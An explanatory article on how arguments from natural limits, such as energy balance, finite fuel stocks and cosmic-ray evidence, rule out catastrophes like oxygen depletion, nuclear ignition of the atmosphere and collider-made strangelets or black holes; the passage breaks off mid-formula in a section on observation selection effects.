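# Natural limits as arguments against global catastrophe scenarios

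## What it means to say that nature rules out a catastrophe

A limit argument is an argument that a feared disaster cannot happen, or cannot pass a certain size or speed, because it would need more of something than nature supplies. Scientists have used such arguments against some of the worst scenarios anyone has proposed, including a nuclear explosion that sets fire to the atmosphere, self-copying machines that consume all life, and a plague that kills the whole human race. They argued that the burning air would lose energy faster than it gained it, the machines would give off too much heat, and the plague would run out of people to infect.

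In *The Era of Global Risk*, an introduction to the study of worldwide disasters, Beard, Rees and colleagues (2023) call scientists' input crucial in helping governments decide which frightening scenarios they can dismiss as science fiction. A sound argument from natural limits is unusually useful for this purpose because it doesn't require a forecast of what people will do. For example, if the fuel for a disaster doesn't exist, the disaster can't happen, whatever anyone intends.

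### The form of the argument

Nature rules out a catastrophe when the scenario needs more of something, such as energy, fuel or living hosts, than nature can supply. If the scenario needs at least q and at most Q is available, it fails by a margin of q/Q. For a chain reaction that has to keep itself going, the margin is the ratio of losses to gains. A fire that loses heat twice as fast as it produces it goes out, with a margin of 2.

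An argument that nature rules out a catastrophe should compare the lowest plausible figure for what the catastrophe needs with the highest plausible figure for what could be available. If the catastrophe is impossible even on those figures, it is also impossible under less favourable conditions. Such calculations therefore often start from an unrealistic assumption, for instance that people burn all the coal. Comparing best guesses would show only that the catastrophe is unlikely.

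The margin must be large enough to cover the remaining uncertainty. A margin of 1.5 is too small to rule out a catastrophe if the inputs could be wrong by a factor of two. With a margin of 60, the conclusion holds even if the data contain large errors, but it could still be wrong if there is a mistake in the reasoning.

(The "planetary boundaries" framework in environmental science uses the word boundary differently, for thresholds that people can cross at their peril.)

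### What the limit rests on

Some limits follow from the laws of physics. For example, energy is conserved, and a hot object radiates heat at a rate that depends on its temperature. Neither law has a known exception, and no amount of ingenuity can get around them. If an argument based on such a limit fails, the error is probably in how the law was applied to the scenario. Someone may have overlooked a source of energy or calculated the wrong quantity.

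Other limits rest on a finite stock, such as the coal in the ground or the number of people alive. The size of a stock is a fact about the world, but any figure for it depends on how people measure it and what they count as part of it. Dugas (1968), in *Increase of Exchangeable Carbon in the Earth's Reservoirs*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, found wide discrepancies between published estimates of the remaining fossil fuel. Later estimates tended to be larger because surveys had become more thorough and recovery methods had improved. Her own total for all the carbon that people could ever release was 2,875 billion tons, or 3,245 billion with shale oil. Keeling, Powell and colleagues (2021), in *Impacts of Changes in Atmospheric O2 on Human Physiology*, used a figure of about 5,000 billion tonnes. The estimate of how much carbon people could extract has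 grown even though the ground holds no more than it did in 1968.

The weakest limits are regularities that biologists have observed in living things, such as the fact that diseases seldom wipe out a whole species. In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) lists infectious disease as a contributing factor in 3.7 percent of the known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. He knows of no credible work that sets out a plausible path to human extinction with a natural pandemic as the primary cause. This is real evidence, but disease has contributed to some extinctions, and no law of nature forbids an exception. The regularity also comes from evolved organisms, so it is a poor guide to designed ones.

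### What exactly the limit forbids

Even a correct limit may rule out less than people suppose. A limit on how fast a process can run, for example, may still let it run to the end. In her paper, Dugas modelled how carbon from burnt fuel would spread between the air, the soil, the surface of the ocean and the deep sea, with the rate of burning levelling off at 5, 10 or 20 times the rate of 1966. The peak concentration of carbon dioxide in the air depended heavily on the rate, but the final concentration was about 8 percent above the level before 1900 in every case, because the same total amount of fuel was burned. (The 8 percent is too low because her model leaves out the chemistry that restricts how much carbon seawater can take up, but this does not affect the point.) A cap on the rate of burning would have lowered the peak, but limiting the final concentration would have required a cap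 on the total.

A natural limit on how quickly a disaster can happen does not show that the disaster is impossible. It still helps if people can use the extra time.

People similarly conflate extinction with global catastrophe. Extinction is the death of every human being, while a global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity or wrecks civilisation but leaves survivors. Writers disagree about the threshold for a catastrophe. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one proposal of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another of the deaths of a tenth of the world's population. Extinction is far more severe than any of these. A disaster that killed 99.9 percent of 8 billion people would still leave 8 million alive. To cause extinction, it would have to kill virtually everyone, across all the environments people inhabit, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or have children.

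It is much easier to show that something cannot kill everyone than to show that it cannot kill billions, and an argument for the first claim often doesn't support the second. ÓhÉigeartaigh considers nuclear war unlikely to cause extinction directly, which is consistent with the estimate he reports from Xia and colleagues (2022) that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people. Disputes go wrong when either side confuses the two claims, by taking an argument against extinction to rule out catastrophe or an argument for catastrophe to establish extinction.

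### A worked example: running out of oxygen

In January 1968 *Newsweek* reported on a paper by LaMont Cole, an ecologist at Cornell University, who asked whether people were destroying the Earth's natural supply of oxygen. According to *January 8, 1968* (2024), on the history website All Our Yesterdays, he asked because people were burning more and more fossil fuel and suburbs were replacing forest and grassland that would otherwise have produced oxygen.

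Cole (1971), in *The Environment and Agriculture*, compared the oxygen used by burning fuel in the United States in 1966 with his estimate of the oxygen that plants within the country produced that year. The plants produced not quite 60 percent of what the fuel used. He concluded that Americans depended on oxygen from elsewhere, mostly from the Pacific Ocean. In his view, if pollution killed enough marine diatoms, the microscopic algae that he credited with about 70 percent of the world's yearly supply, people would start running out of oxygen.

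This calculation includes only flows, or amounts per year, and omits the stock, the amount of oxygen already in the air. The geochemist Wallace Broecker supplied that figure in 1970 in a short article in *Science*, "Man's Oxygen Reserves". The Scripps O2 Program, which tracks oxygen at stations around the world, still endorses his basic point in its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

Keeling and colleagues give the figures needed to redo the calculation. The atmosphere holds 37,125 petamoles of oxygen (a petamole is 10¹⁵ moles), or about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ kilograms. At 12 grams per mole, the entire 5,000 billion tonnes of fossil carbon is about 417 petamoles. Burning it all would use up 1.1 percent of the oxygen if each carbon atom took one oxygen molecule. Fossil fuels also contain hydrogen, which uses up oxygen as it turns to water, so the true ratio is nearer 1.4 molecules per carbon atom, and the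 loss would be about 580 petamoles, or 1.6 percent.

Using up all the oxygen in the atmosphere would take 64 times as much fuel as is available. That figure overstates the margin of safety, because people would be in trouble long before the oxygen ran out. A fairer test is a fall from 21 percent oxygen to 14 percent, which is like living at 17,000 feet (about 5,200 metres). This would use a third of the oxygen and take about 21 times the available fuel, which is still a comfortable margin.

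Cole's fear about the diatoms fails for a related reason. Plants and algae make a great deal of oxygen, but animals, fungi and bacteria use nearly all of it when they eat what the plants and algae have made. Keeling and colleagues estimate that if all photosynthesis stopped and decay consumed every plant and all the organic matter in the soil and permafrost, the atmosphere would lose 435 petamoles of oxygen, or 1.2 percent of its total.

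Cole's style of reasoning would have been right about a smaller world. Broecker's later essay for general readers, *Et tu, O2?*, contrasts the Earth with Biosphere 2, a sealed habitat in which eight people tried to live for two years. The Earth's plants need about 2,000 years to produce as much oxygen as the atmosphere holds, while the plants in Biosphere 2 needed one year to produce as much as its air held. Its designers had also made the soil so rich that bacteria consumed roughly 30 percent more oxygen each day than the plants produced. Because the habitat held so little oxygen, this imbalance became an emergency during the mission. After sixteen months the air was down to 14 percent oxygen, and the managers had to bring in tanks of it.

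The limit depends on how much fuel there is to burn, which is uncertain. Keeling and colleagues estimate that burning fuel reserves would remove 309 petamoles of oxygen, but they say this is not a categorical upper bound. Their figure rises to 580 when they add resources that nobody has yet found or knows how to extract profitably. Far more organic carbon is spread thinly through shale and other rock, but it has almost no value as fuel, and weathering exposes it to the air so slowly that it changes the oxygen level appreciably only over millions of years. The argument therefore assumes that nobody will dig up and burn this rock, which seems a safe assumption, although no law of physics prevents it.

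The finite stock of fuel also rules out a more recent warning about oxygen loss. Livina and colleagues (2015) fitted a parabola to measurements of the declining oxygen level and extended the curve into the future, which gave much larger losses. Keeling and colleagues object that this amounts to assuming that fuel use can keep growing without fuel ever running out.

The oxygen argument does nothing about carbon dioxide. Burning adds roughly as many molecules of carbon dioxide to the air as it removes of oxygen, but the air held only about 277 parts per million of carbon dioxide before industry, against some 209,000 of oxygen. The same change is trivial for one gas and enormous for the other. Keeling and colleagues give results for both in two scenarios, the first of them a high one that they liken to a later scenario with an improbable expansion of coal:

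| | High emissions | Middling emissions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fall in oxygen pressure at sea level by 2300 | 0.8 percent | 0.3 percent |
| Peak carbon dioxide | about 1,200 ppm | about 550 ppm |
| Peak warming | 5.2 °C | 2.9 °C |

Some people saw this at the time. *Man's Impact on the Global Environment* (MIT, 1970), the report of a month-long study by a large group of scientists, estimates in a section titled "Atmospheric Oxygen: Nonproblem" that burning all recoverable fuel would lower oxygen from 20.946 to 20.800 percent of the air. A few pages earlier, the same report calls the long-term consequences of carbon dioxide potentially so serious that scientists must learn much more about them. Cole had raised both concerns, and the reply to him settled only the one about oxygen.

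### The Earth's energy balance

Several limit arguments depend on how the Earth keeps its temperature. Averaged over the globe, day and night, the planet absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre. It can lose that energy only by radiating heat to space. If it absorbs more than it emits, it warms and emits more until the two are equal again, a state called energy balance.

The Stefan-Boltzmann law says how much more. An ideal radiator emits

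F = σT⁴

watts per square metre, where T is its temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero) and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. Setting F to 240 gives a temperature of 255 K, or −18 °C. The ground is some 33 degrees warmer than this on average because greenhouse gases absorb the heat it gives off, and much of the radiation that escapes to space comes from colder air high above. The fourth power makes the balance fairly stiff: 1 percent more absorbed energy raises the radiating temperature by only a quarter of a percent, or about 0.6 °C, before any feedbacks such as melting ice.

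Humans use energy at a rate of about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and nearly all of it ends up as heat. Spread over the Earth's surface, this heat comes to 0.04 watts per square metre, or 1/6,000 of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. By the formula above, it warms the planet by about a hundredth of a degree.

People can change the climate without matching the energy of natural weather systems. A 1970 MIT report considered the objection that nobody could intervene in a system where a single thunderstorm releases as much energy as many hydrogen bombs. It answered that people do intervene, because they reach "leverage points" that control the flow of radiation. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air holds back roughly 4 watts per square metre, a hundred times the heat from all human energy use, and the sun provides that energy. The objection has the right form and correct figures for the supply, but it is wrong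 about q, the amount required, because people do not have to provide the heat themselves.

Direct heating could still matter if energy use kept growing. MIT expected no global effect even from a sixfold rise by 2000. But *Thermal Limits to World Energy-Use* (Lovins 2017), a version of a paper first circulated in 1970, warned that heat from rapidly growing energy use might seriously disturb the global climate. Heat from human energy use would have to grow sixtyfold from today's level to reach 1 percent of absorbed sunlight, which would take about two centuries at 2 percent growth a year.

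## Energy losses and the fear of igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, a few physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what it would do to the air. The bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei, and the heat of fission might make light nuclei fuse, which also releases energy. Air is mostly nitrogen. If nitrogen nuclei near the bomb fused and heated the surrounding air enough to fuse more nitrogen, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere.

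Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes the transcript of a 1991 interview about the episode with Hans Bethe, who led the bomb project's theoretical division. Bethe recalled that he studied the problem, found the reaction "incredibly unlikely", and soon persuaded Teller. Meanwhile, Robert Oppenheimer, soon to head the Los Alamos laboratory, had gone to consult his superior, Arthur Compton. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that Oppenheimer and Compton concluded they needed experiments to confirm that the air would not ignite. Bethe said that Compton never saw his calculations.

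Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the full argument in August 1946, a year after the first bomb test, in a secret Los Alamos report called *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602). They compared the energy that hot air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose. Where they were unsure, they chose the assumption that made ignition easier.

### The energy gained from fusion

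Nuclei are positively charged, so they repel each other. Two nitrogen nuclei need about 8.6 MeV (million electronvolts) of energy to get close enough to fuse easily. Physicists also use the MeV as a unit of temperature, and 1 MeV corresponds to about 11.6 billion degrees. The other common nuclei in air are more stable than nitrogen and would yield less energy.

Two nitrogen nuclei can react in several ways. They can form a silicon nucleus, which releases the most energy, but this happens rarely and the energy leaves as gamma rays, which don't heat the surrounding air. They can turn into oxygen and carbon, which releases about 10 MeV. Or they can turn into magnesium and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), which releases 17.7 MeV by the figures of the time. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller assumed that every reaction released 17.7 MeV.

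They also had to assume how often the nuclei react. Physicists express this as a cross section, the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another, measured in barns (10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). Nobody had measured the cross section for nitrogen on nitrogen, so the report uses about 2 barns, roughly the area within which two nitrogen nuclei would touch. This amounts to assuming that they react whenever they touch. The report does the calculation once with 2 barns at all energies, and again with a lower figure below 8.6 MeV, where nuclei can react only by quantum tunnelling through the barrier.

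The energy gained per nitrogen nucleus per second is then

G = ½NσvQ

where N is the number of nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimetre (4 × 10¹⁹), σ is the cross section, v is the average speed at which two nuclei approach each other, and Q is the energy per reaction. The half is there because each reaction uses two nuclei. At a temperature of 10 MeV, v is about 6 percent of the speed of light, and G comes to 1.3 MeV per microsecond.

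### The energy lost to radiation

At these temperatures the electrons have separated from their nuclei. Fusion heats the nuclei first, and they pass some of the energy to the electrons when they collide. An electron that swerves past a nucleus gives off X-rays called bremsstrahlung ("braking radiation"). Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they carry the energy away.

The nuclei pass energy to the electrons slowly because a nitrogen nucleus is about 26,000 times as heavy as an electron. The electrons therefore stay much cooler than the nuclei, at the temperature where they radiate energy as fast as they receive it. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller solved for that temperature and used it to calculate the energy loss.

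They found that the loss exceeded the gain at every temperature. They called the ratio of loss to gain the safety factor, which measures the margin in this limit argument. It is very large in cooler air, because few collisions have enough energy to overcome the repulsion. At a temperature of 1 MeV, fewer than one collision in 500 has the necessary 8.6 MeV, but at 10 MeV about four in five do, so the safety factor is smaller. Wiescher, in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, quotes the report's abstract, which calls this "disquieting" and gives a safety factor of only about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV.

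The margin of 1.6 is based on the pessimistic assumptions that every nuclear contact causes a reaction and that every reaction releases 17.7 MeV. It also leaves out several ways in which burning air would lose energy. A margin this small would be worrying if it compared best guesses.

### The bomb it would take

To start a self-sustaining reaction, a bomb would have to heat a large enough volume of air. If the volume is too small, the fast particles from each reaction carry their energy out of it. The report estimates that the most energetic alpha particles would travel about 57 metres, so the hot region would need a radius of at least that length.

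A sphere of that size contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei. At a temperature of 10 MeV, each nucleus has an average energy of 15 MeV, for a total of 6 × 10³² MeV, and the electrons add about a quarter more. Fissioning one kilogram of uranium or plutonium releases about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV. Heating the sphere would take the complete fission of about 1.5 million kilograms, even if all the energy went into the air in the right form. About one kilogram fissioned in the Trinity test, the first atomic bomb explosion.

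The explosive power of 1,500 tonnes is equivalent to about 29,000 megatons of TNT. The largest bomb ever exploded, the Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961, released about 50 megatons. A fission bomb would do much worse than the ideal because most of its energy comes out as radiation. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller thought that at most 1 percent would be available to heat the nuclei, which raises the requirement to 150,000 tonnes. They considered a hydrogen bomb potentially more dangerous because its fuel loses less energy to radiation, but they still estimated that it would have to be larger than 1,000 cubic metres.

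Bethe (1946) had already published a simpler argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that March. A bomb contains far more inert material than nuclear fuel, and the explosion has to heat all of it, so the surrounding air or water reaches only about a million degrees. The centre of an ordinary star is at about 20 million degrees, and even there the most important nuclear reactions take millions of years to use up their fuel. This comparison depends on theories about the interiors of stars, so Bethe treated it as supporting evidence for his calculations.

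The two arguments complement each other. Bethe's has a very large margin, since 10 MeV is more than 100,000 times hotter than a million degrees, but it applies only to particular bombs, and he wrote that any improved bomb would need a new analysis before a test. LA-602 has a much smaller margin at its weakest point, but its comparison of energy gains and losses holds however hot a bomb makes the air.

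### What happens if the radiation is trapped

Stars stay hot because their radiation takes a very long time to escape. Could a big enough fireball stay hot the same way?

In fully ionized air, an X-ray travels roughly 40 metres before it hits an electron, so in a much larger fireball it would hit many electrons on its way out. The electrons are so hot that they usually give energy to the X-ray in these collisions, a process called inverse Compton scattering. The electrons therefore lose energy faster when the radiation is trapped, and the nuclei in turn lose more energy to the electrons. The report concludes that these losses would stop a spreading reaction within a few hundred metres.

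The amount of nuclear fuel in air also limits how hot the fireball can get, if radiation stays in it long enough to reach the same temperature as the matter. The energy needed to fill a given space with radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature. Batzel (1975), in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, a letter he wrote as director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, calculated that burning all the nitrogen in a volume of air would bring it to an equilibrium temperature below 1.5 keV, or about 17 million degrees, with more than 99 percent of the energy in the radiation. The safety factor is smallest at 10 MeV, a temperature several thousand times higher.

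In Advanced Science News' *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth’s atmosphere on fire?* (2024), Wiescher says that the atmosphere is too thin to ignite. Density doesn't change the basic safety factor, because denser air speeds up fusion and bremsstrahlung equally, but it does reduce the size of the hot region needed. Air ten times as dense would need a sphere with a tenth of the radius, which would take a hundredth of the energy to heat. This is one reason underwater tests worried people more than tests in air. Seawater is safe because, as Wiescher notes, the reaction between hydrogen and ordinary oxygen is extremely rare and yields little energy.

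### How confident the report was

The abstract of LA-602 says that Compton scattering would make a chain reaction in air "impossible". The final paragraph is more cautious, saying that it would be unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread, and even more so to expect it to spread without limit. But it calls further work "highly desirable" because the argument is complex and lacks a satisfactory experimental basis. LA-602 also mentions a distant possibility that the air could burn in some less simple way that it does not analyse.

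They add that a reaction could be catastrophic worldwide even if it stopped after a few hundred metres, because of the shock to the ground and the radioactive contamination. By the report's figures, a sphere of air 300 metres in radius contains enough nitrogen to release about 1.5 million megatons if all of it fused. The proof that a reaction would die out therefore rules out the destruction of the whole atmosphere, but not a disaster on this smaller scale. The best argument against the smaller disaster is that no bomb comes close to starting the reaction.

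Accounts differ on how certain the physicists were before Trinity. Wiescher and Langanke write that nobody could call ignition impossible, because there were no measurements of how readily the nuclei fused. Bethe told Horgan that he was completely certain the atmosphere would not ignite, and that during the test he worried only about whether the bomb's initiator, which he had helped design, would work. Enrico Fermi took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire, but Bethe said this was a joke to relieve the tension.

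For a bomb of Trinity's size, Bethe has the better case. He pointed out in a 1946 article that the nuclei around a bomb have less energy than the nuclei physicists normally studied in the laboratory, and that theory had always correctly predicted how reactions weaken at low energies. The main danger was an unknown resonance, an energy at which nuclei react unusually readily. He found that even the strongest possible resonance would leave the reaction many powers of ten too weak. The missing measurements mattered more for the much larger bombs that Teller hoped to build. Yet Teller wrote to Fermi in October 1945 that there was "not the remotest possibility" of a hydrogen bomb igniting the air, and that the risk had been greater at Trinity because the physicists then had to extrapolate further from known facts.

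### Three chances in a million

The public heard a different account in 1959, when the novelist Pearl S. Buck described a conversation with Compton in *The American Weekly*. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces the key passages. Compton told her that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. By her account, he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower.

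The figure reappeared in 1975, when Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a nuclear explosion might ignite the air and the oceans. Bethe replied the next year that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote. He shared Dudley's opposition to nuclear war but saw no need to add a false reason to the many good ones.

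Bethe is right that the physics doesn't produce a figure like three in a million. LA-602 calculates a ratio of energies, and if losses exceed gains, the reaction dies out every time. But someone deciding whether to test a bomb also has to consider the chance that the calculation is wrong, which is never exactly zero. Compton may have had something like this in mind. Buck's article gives no calculation, so her figure is poor evidence of the risk, or even of what the project's leaders thought it was.

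### What later measurements showed

The experiments called for in LA-602 began in the early 1950s. Wiescher and Langanke describe how Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the fusion of nitrogen, oxygen and other nuclei. Because of secrecy, the experimenters, including the young physicist Alexander Zucker, were not told directly what the measurements were for. They found that nitrogen nuclei fuse less readily than Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had assumed, so the true safety factor is larger than 1.6.

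Batzel's letter responding to Dudley's warning reports a stronger test. His laboratory simulated a 375-megaton explosion in air, with a nitrogen cross section five times the geometric value at high energies. In the simple 1946 comparison, a fivefold increase would have made the gains exceed the losses at around 10 MeV. The simulated reaction still stopped after producing less than 2.5 percent as much energy as the bomb, because radiation cooled the air too quickly. In a similar simulation of the sea, with more than 100 times the real concentration of deuterium (the heavy form of hydrogen used in bombs), the reaction added only 0.006 percent to the energy of a 500-megaton explosion.

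The laboratory also looked at a more complex way for air to burn, of the kind LA-602 had left open. The physicist J. R. McNally had proposed a chain in which alpha particles react with nitrogen and with a rare form of oxygen. Batzel reported that measured cross sections for these reactions never exceeded a quarter of a barn, less than a tenth of what the chain would need. Livermore designed nuclear weapons and had a stake in the answer, but many of the measurements Batzel cited came from published physics journals.

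Wiescher and Langanke identify a reaction that LA-602 missed, in which neutrons from the bombs turned some of the nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon-14. By the 1960s, the tests had doubled carbon-14's share of the atmosphere's carbon. This reaction did not help the air burn, but overlooked reactions can matter a great deal, as one did in the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test of 1954.

In *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves*, Weaver and Wood (1979) worked out what a planet would need for a nuclear explosion to spread through its air or water. They concluded that neither the Earth's atmosphere nor its oceans could sustain a spreading explosion under any circumstances. An ocean with twenty times as much deuterium could, but starting it would take an explosion of about 20 million megatons, equal to 400,000 Tsar Bombas.

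## Cosmic rays, particle colliders and the record of survival

To find out whether a bomb could ignite the air, physicists had to calculate what would happen in conditions that nobody had observed. Sometimes they can argue more directly that if nature has already done the same thing many times, with at least as much energy and without disaster, people can probably do it safely too. This argument can work even when nobody understands the physics well enough to do the calculation. Physicists have used it mainly to argue that particle colliders are safe.

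### The feared disasters

A particle collider accelerates two beams of particles to nearly the speed of light and collides them. In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides gold nuclei. The physicist Frank Wilczek compared one conceivable product to "ice-9", a fictional substance that freezes an ocean on contact. He thought a disaster implausible, but the press took up the story. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the laboratory's director then asked Wilczek and three other physicists for a report, and they considered three scenarios.

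In vacuum decay, a collision would shift a tiny region of space into a lower-energy state. This could happen only if empty space is not already in its lowest-energy state. The change would spread outward at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

The ice-9 comparison was about strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that contain strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks in ordinary nuclei. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, explain that a positively charged strangelet would be harmless, because it would gather electrons and sit still like any other atom. A negatively charged one would attract nuclei and might absorb them. If it grew to about 0.3 billionths of a gram, it would sink to the centre of the Earth, where it could keep growing until it had turned the planet into a ball about 100 metres in radius.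 Theory suggests that strangelets, if they exist, would be positively charged.

The third fear is a microscopic black hole that stays inside the Earth and slowly swallows it. Colliders could make black holes only if space has extra dimensions that make gravity far stronger than usual at very short distances.

### The argument from cosmic rays

Cosmic rays are particles from space, mostly protons and heavier nuclei. When a cosmic-ray proton with energy E hits a proton at rest, much of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward. The energy available for making new particles is about

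√(2mc²E)

where mc² is 0.94 billion electronvolts, the energy equivalent of a proton's mass. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which the European laboratory CERN started up near Geneva in 2008, was designed for collisions of 14 trillion electronvolts (14 TeV). A cosmic-ray proton needs about 10¹⁷ electronvolts to match that. Some cosmic rays exceed 10²⁰ electronvolts, which for a proton gives more than 400 TeV.

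In 1983 the astrophysicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees used this kind of comparison to argue that colliders would not trigger vacuum decay. The Brookhaven physicists' *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (1999) also used it, and called the disasters "firmly excluded". *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) applied the same reasoning to the LHC.

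The comparison has a gap. In a collider, two beams with equal and opposite momentum meet head-on, so a new particle may be almost at rest. A cosmic ray usually hits something stationary, and whatever it produces flies off at nearly the speed of light. A fast strangelet would probably break up before it stopped, and a fast black hole might pass straight through the Earth. The Earth's survival therefore doesn't show that slow ones are harmless. (The gap makes no difference to vacuum decay, which would spread at the speed of light however fast its starting point was moving.)

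### Slow strangelets

Dar and colleagues estimated that a strangelet moving at less than about a tenth of the speed of light would have a fair chance of surviving collisions with nuclei. But a cosmic ray that hits a stationary nucleus with RHIC's collision energy would throw its products forward at about 99.995 percent of the speed of light. To find slow strangelets in nature, Dar and colleagues turned to collisions between two cosmic rays in space. A few of these collisions are nearly head-on and between nuclei of nearly equal energy, as in a collider.

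Let p be the chance that one collision at RHIC makes a slow, dangerous strangelet. Dar and colleagues calculated that the gas that forms a star like the Sun would have collected about 10¹⁶p such strangelets over 10 billion years. They counted only collisions between nuclei as heavy as lead, which are rare in cosmic rays, so this is probably an underestimate.

A strangelet that consumed a star would release more energy than a supernova. A typical galaxy of 25 billion stars has fewer than five supernovae per thousand years, and astronomers would have noticed if a new type had added half as many again. So

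(2.5 × 10¹⁰ stars) × 10¹⁶p / (10¹⁰ years) < 0.0025 per year

which makes p less than 10⁻¹⁹. RHIC was to produce about 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, so it would make a dangerous strangelet less than once in 500 million years. If a strangelet took much longer to consume a star than to consume the Earth, the evidence from stars would be weaker, but even in their most pessimistic case the figure was five million years.

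The margin is much thinner for the LHC, which also collides lead nuclei, at about 30 times RHIC's energy. Cosmic rays with that much energy are rarer, and Dar and colleagues found that the safety margin fell by a factor of about 53,000, which would cut the five million years to less than a century. They recommended improving the argument or relying more on theory. For example, if collisions between iron nuclei make strangelets at least as readily as those between lead nuclei, the margin grows by a factor of about 10¹¹, because iron is much more common in cosmic rays. By 2008 there was also evidence from RHIC itself, as Ellis and colleagues reported that its measurements agreed well with simple thermodynamic models, which severely limits how many strangelets the LHC could make.

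Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, found several hypothetical cases in which dangerous strangelets could exist despite the astronomical evidence, though none affected the theoretical case against them. Dar and colleagues had already acknowledged one of these cases. If strangelets stopped growing at about the mass of the Earth, every star could contain one without anybody noticing. But for growth to stop at that mass, the laws of physics would have to be tuned to about one part in 10⁴⁹.

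### Stable black holes

Physicists changed their reasons for dismissing the black hole scenario several times. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) describes how they said in 1999 that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, theorists showed that the LHC might. A CERN group answered in 2003 that any black hole would quickly evaporate through Hawking radiation, but no experiment had confirmed this effect, and a pioneer of the theory questioned it the next year. CERN then sought an argument that didn't depend on evaporation. Johnson thinks this history could mean that the researchers began with their conclusion, and he notes that the people assessing the LHC had ties to CERN. These are good reasons to check the new argument carefully, but they don't show that it is wrong.

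In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) made the case in three steps, each assuming that the previous one has failed.

They first argued on more general grounds that the black holes would evaporate. In quantum mechanics, a heavy object decays into lighter ones unless a conservation law forbids it, and no known law would prevent the decay of these black holes, which should last around 10⁻²⁷ seconds.

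Even if these black holes were stable, they would often be electrically charged, because the quarks that collide to make them carry charge. Any charged object loses energy as it passes through matter. Giddings and Mangano calculated that the Earth would stop a black hole with a single unit of charge and a mass of up to about 7 TeV, and that the Sun would stop one of well over 100 TeV. If such black holes were dangerous, cosmic rays would have destroyed the Sun long ago.

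The last possibility is a black hole that loses its charge but doesn't evaporate. Charge loss and evaporation follow from similar quantum principles, so it is hard to see how one could happen without the other, but Giddings and Mangano could not strictly rule out this possibility. A neutral black hole interacts with matter only through gravity, and a fast one could pass through even the Sun.

How quickly a slow-moving black hole would grow inside the Earth depends on the distance at which gravity changes from its strong short-range form to the ordinary inverse-square law. If this crossover distance is less than about 200 ångströms (20 billionths of a metre), the black hole would take longer than the Sun's natural lifetime to do serious damage. If it is more than about 15 ångströms, black holes from cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can still see. The two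 ranges overlap, so they cover every possible distance. Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in the stars.

A white dwarf is the remnant of a burnt-out star, with about the mass of the Sun in a ball the size of the Earth. In the scenarios that threaten the Earth, it is dense enough to stop a neutral black hole. Even if the most energetic cosmic rays were all iron nuclei, which are less efficient at making black holes, a suitable white dwarf would trap more than 5,000 black holes in 10 million years. In the slowest of the main cases Giddings and Mangano considered, a black hole would then take 80 million years to consume the star. They list eight white dwarfs that are heavy enough and have magnetic fields weak enough to let the cosmic rays in. These stars range in age from about 100 million to 2.5 billion years.

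Neutron stars are denser than white dwarfs and could stop black holes that white dwarfs could not. Their strong magnetic fields keep out most of the necessary cosmic rays, so Giddings and Mangano looked at neutron stars that orbit another star. Cosmic rays could make neutral black holes in the companion star, and these could reach the neutron star despite its magnetic field. The black holes would consume the neutron star within about 10 million years, yet some of these pairs are a billion years old. This evidence depends more on what cosmic rays consist of. However, it is mainly a backup, because the black holes that only a neutron star could stop would take around 100 billion years to threaten the Earth.

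The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga argued that a danger remained. Johnson says that Giddings and Mangano answered some but not all of Plaga's points.

### Evidence that only survivors can see

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, point out that the Earth's survival through four billion years of cosmic rays, taken alone, proves less about the risk than it seems to. Even if vacuum decay sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, anyone alive to consider the question would live in a region that had escaped. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only survivors can look at the record.

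We can avoid the bias by looking at things whose destruction would have left people alive. Astronomers would be able to tell if a black hole or strangelet had consumed Mars or a distant star, including the white dwarfs that Giddings and Mangano used. But nobody can see vacuum decay happen elsewhere, because it would arrive at the same moment as the light that revealed it.

For vacuum decay, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If each region of space suffers a catastrophe once every τ years on average, the share still intact after t years is

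e^(−t/τ)

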